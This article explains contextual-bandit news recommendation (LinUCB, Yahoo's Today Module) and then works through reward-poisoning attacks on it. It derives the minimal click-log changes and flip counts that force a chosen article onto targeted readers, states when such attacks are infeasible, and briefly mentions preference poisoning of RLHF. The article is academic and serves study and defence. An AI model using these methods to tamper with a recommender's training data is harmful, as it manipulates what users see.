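# Data poisoning attacks on contextual bandits and their effect on personalised recommendation

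## How does a contextual bandit choose which news article to show?

A contextual bandit is a learning algorithm that makes repeated choices. In each round it receives a description of the situation, picks one option from a list, and observes how well that option did, but not how the others would have done. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines has to spend money playing them to find out which one pays best. Websites use contextual bandits to pick articles, products, songs and advertisements for individual visitors.

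Because the algorithm learns from a record of its past choices and their results, anyone who can alter that record can alter its later choices. Data poisoning means changing the data an algorithm learns from so that it learns what the attacker wants. On a news site, the attacker might want a particular article to reach a particular kind of reader. How hard this is depends on how the algorithm uses clicks to choose articles. The standard worked example is Yahoo's front page in 2009.

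### The Yahoo front page as a bandit problem

The most prominent panel on that page was the Today Module. Human editors refreshed a pool of articles every hour, and the panel displayed four of them, one highlighted with a large picture and a short summary. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) set out to choose the highlighted article separately for each visitor.

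The usual recommendation methods of the time were poorly suited to choosing news articles. Collaborative filtering, for instance, finds people with overlapping reading histories and suggests to each what the others liked. That works when the catalogue barely changes and readers have long histories, but news stories come and go within hours, and many visitors to a front page have no history.

In bandit vocabulary, each article in the pool is an arm. The context is the vector of numbers that describes the current reader. The reward is 1 if the reader clicks on the highlighted article and 0 otherwise. An article's expected reward is therefore the probability that the current reader clicks on it, and an algorithm that maximises total reward maximises clicks.

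Suppose the module highlights a football story and the reader does not click. The site logs a zero for that story but nothing for the recipe or the election report, because it cannot observe whether the reader would have clicked on either if it had been highlighted instead. By contrast, once a person has labelled an email, the developer of a spam filter can check any answer the filter might have given. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) points out that the log is therefore biased towards whatever the site was already showing. An article that happens to get few clicks in its first twenty showings may never be shown again.

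### Exploration, exploitation and regret

A contextual bandit can either exploit what it has learned, by showing the article with the best record so far, or explore, by showing another article to learn more about it. An algorithm that only exploits can keep showing a mediocre article because it never tries the alternatives, while one that only explores never uses what it has learned.

The simplest compromise is ε-greedy. The algorithm shows a random article on a small fraction ε of visits and the article with the highest estimated click rate on the rest. This is easy to build, but the random choices don't use what the algorithm has learned, so an article that ten thousand readers have ignored is as likely to be picked at random as one that arrived a minute ago.

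Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms direct the exploration by adding an exploration bonus to each arm's estimated reward. The bonus is large when there is little evidence about the arm. The algorithm picks the arm with the highest sum, called its UCB score, so it may pick an arm because the estimated reward is high or because there is little evidence about it. In the second case, showing the arm adds evidence and shrinks the bonus, and the algorithm keeps picking the arm only if readers click.

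To compare algorithms, researchers use regret, the expected reward lost by not always picking the best arm for each context. Over $T$ rounds it is

$$R(T) = \mathbf{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\mu(x_t, b_t) - \mu(x_t, a_t)\bigr).$$

Here $\mu(x, a)$ is the expected reward of arm $a$ in context $x$. In round $t$, the reader has context $x_t$, the algorithm picks arm $a_t$, and $b_t$ is the best arm for that reader. If the best article for a reader has a 6% chance of a click and the site shows one with a 4% chance, that visit adds 0.02 to the regret. Some regret is unavoidable, since exploration means showing articles that may turn out to be worse. The goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per visit tends to zero. For variants of the Yahoo algorithm, the known bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so four times as many visits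 only about doubles the bound on total loss.

### LinUCB, step by step

The algorithm of Li and colleagues is LinUCB. It applies the UCB idea to readers who differ from each other, and it assumes that the expected reward is a linear function of the context. In the simpler version, the "disjoint" form, every article has its own linear model:

$$\mathbf{E}[r \mid x, a] = x^\top \theta_a.$$

Here $x$ is the reader's feature vector and $\theta_a$ is a list of unknown coefficients for article $a$, one per entry of $x$. Each coefficient measures how much the corresponding feature raises or lowers the chance of a click on the article. The models are called disjoint because articles share no coefficients, so a click on one article doesn't change the estimates for the others.

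Estimating $\theta_a$ takes the article's past showings. Stack the contexts of the readers who saw article $a$ into a matrix $X_a$, one row per showing, and put the corresponding zeros and ones into a column $y_a$. LinUCB then fits the coefficients by ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It minimises $\|y_a - X_a\theta\|^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$, and the solution is

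$$\hat\theta_a = V_a^{-1} X_a^\top y_a, \qquad V_a = X_a^\top X_a + \lambda I.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty (Li and colleagues use 1) and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero when there is little data. It also guarantees that $V_a$ has an inverse, even for an article nobody has seen yet.

The estimated reward for a new reader is $x^\top\hat\theta_a$. To this LinUCB adds the exploration bonus $\alpha\sqrt{x^\top V_a^{-1}x}$, and it shows the article with the highest UCB score:

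$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left( x_t^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x_t^\top V_a^{-1} x_t} \right).$$

The matrix $V_a$ is in effect a tally of the kinds of reader who have seen the article. Suppose there are two kinds of reader, students with the vector (1, 0) and pensioners with the vector (0, 1), and $\lambda$ is 1. If 99 students and 3 pensioners have seen an article, $V_a$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the bonus is $\alpha/10$ for a student and $\alpha/2$ for a pensioner. The pensioner's bonus is larger because the site has shown the article to far fewer pensioners. If five of the students and none of the pensioners clicked, the estimated rewards are 0.05 for a student and 0 for a pensioner.

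The constant $\alpha$ controls how much uncertainty counts. Li and colleagues derive a value from a probability guarantee,

$$\alpha = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}.$$

With this $\alpha$, the true expected reward lies within one bonus of the estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the past rewards are independent given the contexts. For $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $\alpha = 2.358$. In the toy case, that makes the bonus 0.236 for a student and 1.179 for a pensioner, both far larger than a click rate of 5%. About 55,600 students would have to see the article before their bonus fell to one percentage point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may be too cautious in practice, and they chose $\alpha$ for their experiments by trying out values on data.

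After showing an article, LinUCB updates its data for that article only. It adds $xx^\top$ to $V_a$ and, if the reader clicked, adds $x$ to the running sum $X_a^\top y_a$. If each reader is described by six numbers, LinUCB needs to store only a six-by-six matrix and a list of six numbers for each article, however many people have seen it. A new article starts with $V_a = \lambda I$ and an estimated reward of zero, so its initial score is just its bonus.

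Clicks enter these formulas only through the column $y_a$. The matrix $V_a$ contains contexts and no rewards, so the same contexts and $\alpha$ give the same bonus whether or not past readers clicked.

The disjoint form has an obvious weakness: it starts from nothing with every new article, even if the site has already shown fifty others on the same topic. For this reason Li and colleagues also built a "hybrid" form, which adds a second linear term:

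$$\mathbf{E}[r] = z^\top\beta + x^\top\theta_a.$$

The vector $z$ describes the combination of reader and article, and all articles share the coefficients $\beta$. If readers of a certain kind tend to click on political stories, the algorithm can learn this from old political stories and apply it to a new one. Sharing coefficients makes the computation more complicated, because the regressions no longer separate and the uncertainty about one article depends on data about the others. The matrices still have a fixed size, so the computation stays fast.

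### Six numbers for each reader

Yahoo's raw description of each reader had 1,193 entries, covering gender, ten age bands, about 200 locations and about 1,000 categories of past behaviour on Yahoo's sites. Its description of each article had 83 entries, taken from the article's web address and topic labels that editors had attached.

Li and colleagues compressed the reader data in three stages. First, they fitted a model to predict clicks from pairs of reader and article features, using data from September 2008, when some visitors saw randomly chosen articles. They then used the fitted weights to describe each reader by their tastes for categories of article. Finally, they grouped readers with similar tastes into five clusters. Each reader's final vector contains five numbers that add up to one and measure how strongly the reader belongs to each cluster, plus a sixth number that is always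 1 and lets the model learn an article's general popularity. The same procedure gave six numbers per article, and multiplying every reader number by every article number gave the 36 entries of $z$ in the hybrid form.

This context describes a reader only coarsely. About 85% of readers had more than half of their membership in a single cluster, and about 40% had more than four fifths, so for most visitors the context was close to a label with five possible values. Li and colleagues kept it small partly because storing and retrieving long descriptions of every visitor would have been impractical for a live service.

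### How to test a bandit on old data

An old log contains clicks only for the articles that the old system showed, so it doesn't record how readers would have responded to different articles chosen by a new algorithm. The new algorithm could be tested on simulated readers, but the results would depend on how good the simulator is. Li and colleagues instead used a replay method, which requires a log of visits on which the site picked the article uniformly at random.

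The evaluator goes through this log in order. For each visit, it computes which article the algorithm under test would have picked for that reader. If the site actually showed that article, the evaluator keeps the event, counts the reward, and passes the event to the algorithm to learn from. Otherwise, it discards the event and leaves the algorithm unchanged. With $K$ articles in the pool, a match occurs with probability $1/K$, whoever the reader is and whichever article the algorithm picks. The kept events are therefore a fair sample of what would have happened live. Li and colleagues proved that every possible history has the same probability under replay as it would live, as long as visits are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

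Yahoo's pool held about 20 articles at a time, so replay discards roughly 95% of the logged events. Replay also assumes that events are independent, which is not quite true of a news site, where articles leave the pool, business rules sometimes force a story onto the page, and people are less likely to click on a headline they have already seen five times. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, therefore checked replay against live traffic from ten days in November 2009. Once they counted repeated views of an article by the same person as one view, the click rates from replay came very close to those of a live serving rule, both for each article and for each day. The error shrank with more data at about the rate the theory predicts.

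### What the 2010 experiment found

In the original experiment, Li and colleagues used logs from May 2009 in which articles had been chosen at random. They tuned each algorithm's parameter on about 4.7 million events from 1 May and evaluated the algorithms on about 36 million events from 3 to 9 May. They imagined splitting the traffic into a small "learning bucket", where the bandit explores, and a "deployment bucket", where everyone else is always shown the article with the highest current estimated click rate. Yahoo kept its true click rates secret, so the results are given as multiples of the click rate for randomly chosen articles.

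| Algorithm | Deployment, all data | Deployment, 1% of data | Learning, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ignoring context | 1.596 | 1.234 | 1.326 |
| UCB, ignoring context | 1.594 | 1.354 | 1.569 |
| ε-greedy with disjoint linear models | 1.769 | 1.262 | 1.309 |
| UCB, run separately in each cluster | 1.781 | 1.398 | 1.677 |
| LinUCB, disjoint | 1.795 | 1.382 | 1.647 |
| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.730 | 1.482 | 1.663 |

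Disjoint LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than context-free ε-greedy in the deployment bucket. It also beat the best result any context-free algorithm could have achieved with hindsight (1.615), so the gain must come from matching articles to readers. When data were plentiful, ε-greedy with the same linear models did nearly as well, so the exploration bonus contributed little. The bonus helped in the learning bucket because it wasted fewer visits on unpromising articles.

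Hybrid LinUCB overtakes the disjoint form when data are scarce. With only 1% of the events available for learning, the hybrid form got 20.1% more clicks than ε-greedy, while the disjoint form got 12% more. A site with a huge pool of articles and too few readers to try them all has this shortage of data, and shared coefficients should help there.

These results come from one website in one week, with a single run per algorithm. The later check against live traffic also gives some reason to doubt the exact percentages. Li and colleagues plotted one learning algorithm's daily ratio of replayed to live click rates against another's. The slope was 1.019 for one pair and 1.113 for a pair that included a more finely personalised model. A deviation like the second could allow an error about as large as the 12.5% itself. The broad finding that even a crude description of the reader increases clicks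 by roughly a tenth is better supported, since several quite different algorithms show it.

Li and colleagues also tried a warm start, in which a bandit begins with a log of past interactions instead of with nothing. They used the 2008 data to estimate how far each kind of reader's click rate departs from an article's average, and added this correction to the bandit's estimates. This helped on the tuning data, but the results were less stable than those of algorithms that learned everything from scratch. UCB had particular trouble because its bonus shrinks as an article is shown more times, whether or not the starting estimates were right, so an initial bias is hard to undo. Li and colleagues left warm starts out of the main evaluation.

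### Contextual bandits in use today

Some live systems still use LinUCB, and it is a simplified description of many others. Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, describe how the American retailer Target uses the disjoint form on its product pages to select and order seven of 18 possible rows of recommendations, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 for none. In a live test of almost two weeks, click-through rose by 4.9% on the web and 2.4% in the app compared with a fixed order. Other companies keep the bandit framework but replace the linear model. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, report that Spotify has used a neural network since March 2025 to set the mix of music and podcasts on each listener's Home page, with random exploration on 1.5% of choices. For podcast recommendations, *Impatient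 Bandits* (2025) presents a method for rewards that arrive late, and Spotify later rolled out a version of its estimation procedure to all users. Spotify's engineers confirm that the company uses contextual bandits for recommendation in a January 2026 post, *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation*. The fantasy sports platform Dream11 uses a bandit beyond recommendation. Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization*, describe how it changes the size of the contests users can join, using a UCB rule, and report 0.51% more revenue. Che and McInerney (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, write that engineers of production systems often prefer plain random exploration, which is simple and works with any model.

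### Why the updates come in batches

LinUCB as written updates its estimates after every visit, but live systems rarely update that often. Ma and colleagues note that updates often happen several times an hour, or at night when fewer people visit. In November 2009, Yahoo's live serving rule refreshed its click estimates every five minutes. Target retrains its model once a day on data from recent days, and Che and McInerney treat daily updates as typical of recommendation platforms.

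A contextual bandit can pick an article with a few multiplications, but updating its model can require a production process. In *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, Yu and Oh (2026) list possible obstacles to updating: expensive retraining, joining logs from different systems, privacy checks, and human validation of the new model. Sometimes the reward is also slow to arrive. A click arrives within seconds, but a service that measures whether a listener is still using it after a month has to wait a month for the result.

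In theory, the delay adds little regret. Yu and Oh give algorithms whose regret is close to the best possible although the number of updates grows only as $\log\log T$, which barely changes between a million visits and a billion. In the formulas above, the matrix behind the exploration bonus depends only on contexts, while the coefficients also depend on clicks. Because contexts are available at once, their method keeps the matrix current and updates the coefficients only at the next scheduled regression.

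A site that updates in the plain way keeps both parts fixed between updates. It applies the same policy, a rule for choosing an article from the context, to every reader, and stores new clicks in a log until the next regression uses them.

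## How can altered click records change the article it picks?

In a scenario analysed by Ma and colleagues, an intruder gets into the back end of a news site at night and alters some of the rewards in that day's click log, but doesn't touch the code, the articles or the readers' profiles. The site then runs its regression as usual. From the next morning, it shows an article chosen by the intruder to the readers the intruder targeted.

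### What the attacker knows and can change

The attacker picks a target context $x^*$ and a target arm $a^*$, and tries to make the algorithm show $a^*$ to every reader whose vector is $x^*$, for instance to push one article to readers from a certain political base. If the vector is as coarse as Yahoo's six numbers, different readers can share it, and the attack reaches all of them on every visit until the site next changes its policy. The target can be any article in the pool, even the one with the lowest score for those readers.

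Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its settings, including $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, and can read every past context, article shown and reward in the log. The attacker can change any past reward by any amount but does not change the contexts or the choices of article. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) analyses the separate problem of adding made-up records, for bandits that ignore context.

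These are generous assumptions. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) made similar ones in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, but called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic. They argued that an attacker could use similar data instead, and that assuming full knowledge shows the worst case. Knowledge of the data is more realistic for a click log, since anyone who can rewrite the log can presumably read it. It is less obvious how they would learn $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. LinUCB can also discard old records once it has added them to its running sums. If a site does this, an attacker can alter only the records since the last update, unless they can edit the sums too.

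Researchers had already studied this kind of tampering in supervised learning, where every training example comes with an answer to learn from. Biggio and colleagues added made-up examples to the training data of a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, and chose them to raise its error rate. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) described the general problem behind the bandit attack, which is to find the smallest change to the training data that makes the trained model do what the attacker wants. This is hard for most models, because the attacker has to retrain the model to see the effect of a change. LinUCB is easier to attack because it uses ridge regression, which has an exact formula that lets the attacker calculate the effect of any change in advance.

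### Weak and strong attacks

Write $s_a$ for the UCB score that article $a$ has for the target context before the attack, and $s_a'$ for its score afterwards. A weak attack succeeds if the target article ends with the highest score:

$$s'_{a^*} > s'_a \quad \text{for every } a \neq a^*.$$

A strong attack requires a lead of at least $\epsilon$, the attack margin, which is a small positive number that the attacker chooses:

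$$s'_{a^*} \ge s'_a + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } a \neq a^*.$$

A weak attack, which puts the target article ahead by any margin, is enough to get it shown. However, there is no smallest weak attack. If one change to the rewards puts the target ahead by 0.001, a slightly smaller change puts it ahead by 0.0005, and a still smaller one by 0.00025. These changes approach one that produces a tie, which doesn't count as success. A program that searches for the smallest successful change therefore has no solution to return.

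*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) explains this for a related attack. The strict inequality describes an open set, which excludes its own boundary, so the minimum may not exist. Replacing ">" with "at least $\epsilon$ more" includes the boundary, but the attacker must then make a slightly larger change than necessary. With a margin of 0.001, the value in the experiments of Ma and colleagues, the extra change is usually trivial.

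### How much one reward moves a score

The estimated reward of article $a$ for the target context is

$$x^{*\top}\hat\theta_a = x^{*\top}V_a^{-1}X_a^\top y_a = p_a \cdot y_a, \qquad p_a = X_a V_a^{-1} x^*.$$

The estimate is a weighted sum of the article's past rewards. The vector $p_a$ holds the weights, one for each time the site showed the article. If the attacker adds $\Delta_a$ to the rewards $y_a$, the estimate changes by $p_a \cdot \Delta_a$.

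Altering the clicks does not change the exploration bonus, $\alpha\sqrt{x^{*\top}V_a^{-1}x^*}$, because $V_a$ contains only contexts. The same holds for OFUL, the relative of LinUCB that Ma and colleagues attack in their experiments. Its $\alpha$ varies from article to article as data accumulate, but it depends on $V_a$ and not on the rewards. The attacker can therefore compute every bonus once and treat it as a constant.

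Putting these pieces together gives the attack as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_a \|\Delta_a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{a^*} + p_{a^*}\cdot\Delta_{a^*} \ \ge\ \epsilon + s_a + p_a\cdot\Delta_a \quad \text{for every } a \neq a^*.$$

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints. It has one unknown for each logged display and one constraint for each rival article. Standard software finds the best solution if one exists, as it nearly always does unless the log holds nothing relevant to the target context. The sum of squares is a proxy for the risk of detection, on the assumption that smaller changes are harder to notice.

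*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) derives the same kind of program, including the margin, for bandits that ignore context. It also covers ε-greedy, which has no bonus, so the attacker only has to give the target the highest average. The attacker can't control the random choices, but some of them land on the target anyway. With 20 articles and random exploration on 5% of visits, a successful attack gets the target shown on 95.25% of visits, including 0.25% from random choices.

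### The cheapest change against one rival

With a single rival $r$, the program has a solution that fits on one line. Let $t$ be the target article and let

$$g = s_r - s_t + \epsilon$$

be the gap that the attack has to close, margin included. If $g$ is zero or negative, the target already leads by enough and the attacker can go home. Otherwise the two changes together must satisfy

$$p_t\cdot\Delta_t - p_r\cdot\Delta_r \ge g.$$

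Stack the unknowns into one long vector $\Delta = (\Delta_t, \Delta_r)$ and the weights into another, $q = (p_t, -p_r)$. The constraint becomes $q\cdot\Delta \ge g$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $q\cdot\Delta$ is never larger than $\|q\|\,\|\Delta\|$, so the length of $\Delta$ must be at least $g/\|q\|$. The only vector of that length that satisfies the constraint points in the same direction as $q$. This gives

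$$\Delta_t = \frac{g\,p_t}{\|p_t\|^2+\|p_r\|^2}, \qquad \Delta_r = -\frac{g\,p_r}{\|p_t\|^2+\|p_r\|^2},$$

at a total squared cost of $g^2/(\|p_t\|^2+\|p_r\|^2)$.

The attacker changes each reward in proportion to its weight. This raises the target article's score and lowers the rival's, and the score of the article with the larger $\|p_a\|^2$ changes more.

### A worked example with two articles

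This example uses the two kinds of reader from before, students with the vector (1, 0) and pensioners with the vector (0, 1), with $\lambda = 1$. The site has shown article A to 99 students, of whom 20 clicked, and article B to another 99, of whom 10 clicked. The attacker wants students to see B.

For both articles, the entry of $V_a$ for students is 99 + 1 = 100. The estimated rewards are therefore 20/100 = 0.20 for A and 10/100 = 0.10 for B. Both bonuses are $\alpha/10$, so they cancel, and with $\epsilon = 0.001$ the gap is $g = 0.101$.

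Every student's record has weight 1/100, and every pensioner's record has weight 0. For each article, $\|p_a\|^2 = 99 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0099$. The formula then gives

$$\frac{0.101 \times 0.01}{0.0099 + 0.0099} \approx 0.051.$$

Each of the 99 rewards for B rises by about 0.051, and each of the 99 rewards for A falls by the same amount. B's estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.1505, and A's falls from 0.20 to 0.1495. The pensioners' records don't change, and pensioners still see the same article.

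A real log contains only zeros and ones, so a click recorded as 1.051 would look strange. An attacker limited to whole clicks can change zeros to ones for B, ones to zeros for A, or do some of each. Each change closes the gap between the two click rates by 0.01, so ten changes produce a tie, and changing 11 of the 198 records makes the site pick B. If the original rates of 20% for A and 10% for B were accurate, the site now loses half its clicks from students.

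With a bigger log, the attacker has to alter more records, but about the same share of them. Suppose the site has shown each article to 9,999 students, with 2,000 clicks for A and 1,000 for B. The estimates are the same as before, but each flip now moves a score by only 0.0001, so the attacker needs 1,010 flips, which is still about 5% of the records.

The attack can be easier when B has been shown less often than A. Suppose that only 80 students have seen B and it has eight clicks, so its click rate is about the same as before. With $\alpha = 2.358$, the value from Li and colleagues' formula, B's exploration bonus is 0.262, compared with 0.236 for A. B's larger bonus and the greater weight of each of its records reduce the number of flips needed from 11 to seven.

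### Which records change most

In the example every student's record counts equally, but with richer contexts the weights differ. The weight of the $i$-th display of article $a$ is $x_i^\top V_a^{-1}x^*$, where $x_i$ is the context of the reader who saw it. If an article's past readers are spread evenly in all directions, $V_a$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the weight is roughly proportional to the inner product $x_i^\top x^*$. Readers who resemble the target reader then have large positive weights. Changing their click records moves the prediction most, because their past behaviour is the best evidence of what the target reader will do.

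A reader whose vector points away from $x^*$ has a negative weight. Suppose the context is a single number, +1 for left-leaning readers and −1 for right-leaning ones. The linear model has one coefficient, $\theta$, and predicts a reward of $\theta$ for left-leaning readers and $-\theta$ for right-leaning ones. A click from a right-leaning reader lowers $\theta$, which lowers the predicted reward for left-leaning readers. An attacker who wants left-leaning readers to see the article should therefore add clicks from left-leaning readers and erase clicks from right-leaning ones.

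Ma and colleagues simulated an attack and plotted how it changed each arm's rewards, with the records sorted by their inner product with the target context. The attack lowered the rival arms' rewards where the inner product was large and raised them where it was very negative. It did the reverse for the target arm.

Yahoo's reader vectors have no negative entries, so no two readers are opposites in this simple sense. Negative weights can still occur, because $V_a^{-1}$ depends on how the other readers are distributed. For example, lowering the points at one end of a regression line raises the line at the other end.

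Mei and Zhu gave a clear example of this, using the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. An ordinary regression finds a fall of about 0.1 days per year, a sign of warming. Their imaginary attacker wants to hide this trend by changing the yearly counts. With a squared penalty on the changes, the solution is again a multiple of a weight vector. Using the rounded slope, the attacker lowers counts before 1950 and raises counts after it, by 0.1 days for each year of distance from 1950. The largest change is five days, and the fitted line becomes flat.

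When the cost is the sum of absolute changes, the attack alters only the last year on the chart and leaves the other hundred alone. The formula gives a change of roughly 170 days, which anyone familiar with Wisconsin would notice. An absolute cost concentrates the tampering on the most influential record, while a squared cost spreads small changes over many records. The bandit attack works with either, and the attacker's choice should depend on what the site is likely to check.

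### Several rivals at once

A real pool has many rivals, but the problem stays manageable because in disjoint LinUCB, changing one article's rewards moves only that article's score. To move the score of article $a$ by an amount $d$, the smallest change to its rewards is proportional to $p_a$ and has squared Euclidean norm $d^2/\|p_a\|^2$. The attacker then only has to choose the target's final score $L$. Given $L$, the attacker lowers any rival above $L - \epsilon$ to that level and leaves the rest unchanged.

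Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero shows that the best $L$ is a weighted average of the target's old score and the old scores (plus $\epsilon$) of the rivals that have to come down. Each article's weight is $1/\|p_a\|^2$, so articles whose scores take larger reward changes to move count for more. If rewards may take any value, the problem therefore reduces from thousands of unknown rewards to the single unknown $L$.

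One of the simulated trials of Ma and colleagues had five arms and contexts of ten numbers, with arm 2 as the target:

| Arm | UCB score before | UCB score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 2 (target) | 0.097 | 0.605 |
| 3 | 0.959 | 0.604 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| 5 | 0.818 | 0.604 |

The attack raised arm 2's score and lowered those of arms 3 and 5 until they were 0.001 below it. Arms 1 and 4 were already below that level, so changing their rewards would have been unnecessary. The unweighted average of the old scores of arms 2, 3 and 5 is 0.625, close to the actual level of 0.605, so the three scores must have been about equally hard to change.

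In the hybrid form of LinUCB, articles share some coefficients, so the attacker couldn't treat each article separately. The attacker would still have a quadratic program to solve, because the estimates are still linear in the rewards and the bonuses still depend only on contexts.

### From fractions to whole clicks

For real click data, Ma and colleagues needed every reward to be exactly 0 or 1 after the attack. Choosing which clicks to flip is a combinatorial problem, so they first let each altered reward take any value between 0 and 1, which keeps the program quadratic. They then rounded rewards above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. Because rounding can make the attack fail, they tried 10,000 thresholds and, among those that still ranked the target first, kept the one with the fewest flips.

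This method doesn't always find the smallest number of flips. In the example with students, the relaxed program can only raise B's 89 zeros and lower A's 20 ones. All 109 records have the same weight, so each moves by the same amount, about 0.093. A threshold then flips all of B's zeros, all of A's ones, or nothing. The method therefore needs at least 20 flips, when 11 would be enough. The example is unusually bad for this method because so many records are identical. With more varied readers, a threshold can separate the influential records from the rest.

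For a single target context and the disjoint model, the attacker can also find the smallest number of flips exactly, without a relaxation. The attacker fixes the number of flips on the target article and uses them on the records where a flip raises its score the most. The attacker then lowers the score of each rival that is still too high, again starting with the most influential records. The attacker repeats this for every possible number of flips on the target and keeps the smallest total. The method is exact because flips on different articles don't interact, and because flipping an article's most influential records moves its score the most for a given number of flips.

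### Several target contexts

An attacker may want to show the same article to several kinds of reader. Ma and colleagues note that, for a finite list of target contexts, the attacker only needs to repeat the constraints for each one. With three contexts and 20 articles, the problem is still a quadratic program, but it has 57 linear constraints instead of 19. The attacker could use the same construction to assign a different target article to each context.

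The number of extra flips needed to target more contexts depends on how much those contexts overlap. Suppose the site has also shown each article to 24 pensioners, with five clicks for A and three for B. The estimates for pensioners are 0.20 and 0.12, each flip changes an estimate by 0.04, and three flips put B ahead. Students and pensioners have no records in common, so changing the pick for both groups takes 11 + 3 = 14 flips. If many readers were a mixture of the two types, one flip could help with both targets.

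Targets can also conflict. In the model with one political coefficient, any change that raises an article's estimated reward for left-leaning readers lowers it by the same amount for right-leaning ones, so only a favourable bonus could rank the article first for both groups. Adding a constant to the context, like Yahoo's sixth number, removes this conflict because the model can then raise the article's estimate for everyone. Ma, Sun and colleagues proved that an attacker can impose any target policy on learners that keep a separate reward estimate for each action in each state, with no shared coefficients, provided that every action appears in the log at least once for every state.

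Choosing which whole clicks to flip is much harder when there are several contexts. Each flip changes several scores by different amounts, and a record that helps with one target may hurt another, so the attacker can no longer just take the most influential records first. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) face the same difficulty in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, where a language model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Under their assumptions, reversing a given choice always adds the same vector to the training gradient. The attacker needs a set of reversals whose vectors add up to a given total. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and they use approximate methods.

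The attacker might want to reach every reader with more than half their membership in a certain cluster, but that set is infinite, and no solver can take one constraint for each possible vector. Checking only the corners of the region is not enough, because the target article can win at every corner and still lose somewhere in between. The estimated rewards are linear, so they take their smallest value at a corner, but the article's bonus can be lower between two corners than at either of them. For example, a reader who is half student and half pensioner gets a smaller bonus than a pure student or a pure pensioner when the site has shown the article equally often to both groups. The attacker could impose the constraints on a fine grid of contexts with a larger margin, but would have to alter more rewards to do it.

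## When can no change to the rewards succeed?

An attacker who rewrites clicks can change an article's estimated reward but not its exploration bonus. This is usually enough, but the attack fails if neither the target article nor one of its rivals has any evidence in the log about the target context, and the target's bonus isn't large enough to win by itself. Both estimates then stay at zero, whatever rewards the attacker logs. Ma and colleagues proved exactly when this happens, assuming that a reward can take any value. If every reward has to be 0 or 1, the attacker fails in more cases and may be temporarily unable to rank the target above a new article.

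### The feasibility theorem

An article's past readers overlap with a context $x$ if at least one of them has a vector whose inner product with $x$ is not zero. Without overlap, $X_a x = 0$, so $x$ lies in the null space of $X_a$. For example, if only students (1, 0) have seen an article, its past readers do not overlap with pensioners (0, 1).

Let $t$ be the target article and let $b_a = \alpha_a\sqrt{x^\top V_a^{-1}x}$ be the exploration bonus of article $a$ for context $x$. The subscript on $\alpha_a$ allows for algorithms that use a different value for each article. Ma and colleagues proved that no strong attack can make the algorithm show $t$ to readers with context $x$ if and only if some rival $r$ meets both of these conditions:

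- **No overlap:** $X_t x = 0$ and $X_r x = 0$.
- **Bonus too small:** $b_t < b_r + \epsilon$.

One such rival is enough to block the attack, even if the attacker could beat the other 18 articles in the pool.

The proof uses the weights $p_a = X_a V_a^{-1}x$, which determine how far each reward moves the estimate. These weights are all zero exactly when $X_a x = 0$. Suppose first that $X_a x = 0$. Then $V_a x = X_a^\top X_a x + \lambda x = \lambda x$, so $V_a^{-1}x = x/\lambda$ and $p_a = X_a x/\lambda = 0$. Conversely, suppose that $p_a = 0$. Multiplying by $X_a^\top$ gives $X_a^\top X_a V_a^{-1}x = 0$. Since $X_a^\top X_a = V_a - \lambda I$, we get $x = \lambda V_a^{-1}x$, and therefore $X_a x = \lambda p_a = 0$.

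If a rival meets both conditions, every weight for it and for the target is zero. Their estimated rewards are therefore zero before and after any attack, so the target's score is $b_t$ and the rival's is $b_r$. The target then doesn't lead by $\epsilon$, however the attacker changes the rewards in the log.

Suppose instead that no rival meets both conditions. If the target has some overlap, the attacker adds $k p_t$ to its rewards, which raises its score by $k\|p_t\|^2$, enough to beat every rival when $k$ is large. If the target has no overlap, its score is fixed at $b_t$, but the attacker can lower the score of every rival that has overlap by subtracting a multiple of $p_r$ from that rival's rewards. A rival without overlap must fail the bonus condition, so its score is already at least $\epsilon$ below the target's. The attack succeeds because each article has its own rewards, so the attacker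 can make all these changes without one affecting another.

This obstacle comes from the contexts. In a bandit that ignores context, every record of an article has the same positive weight, and Liu and Shroff proved that an attack with any chosen margin exists for any set of rewards. Attacks during learning succeed under a different condition. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) expresses this condition as the feasibility of a convex program, and *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) extends it to problems where each choice also affects the next situation.

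### Why LinUCB and OFUL differ

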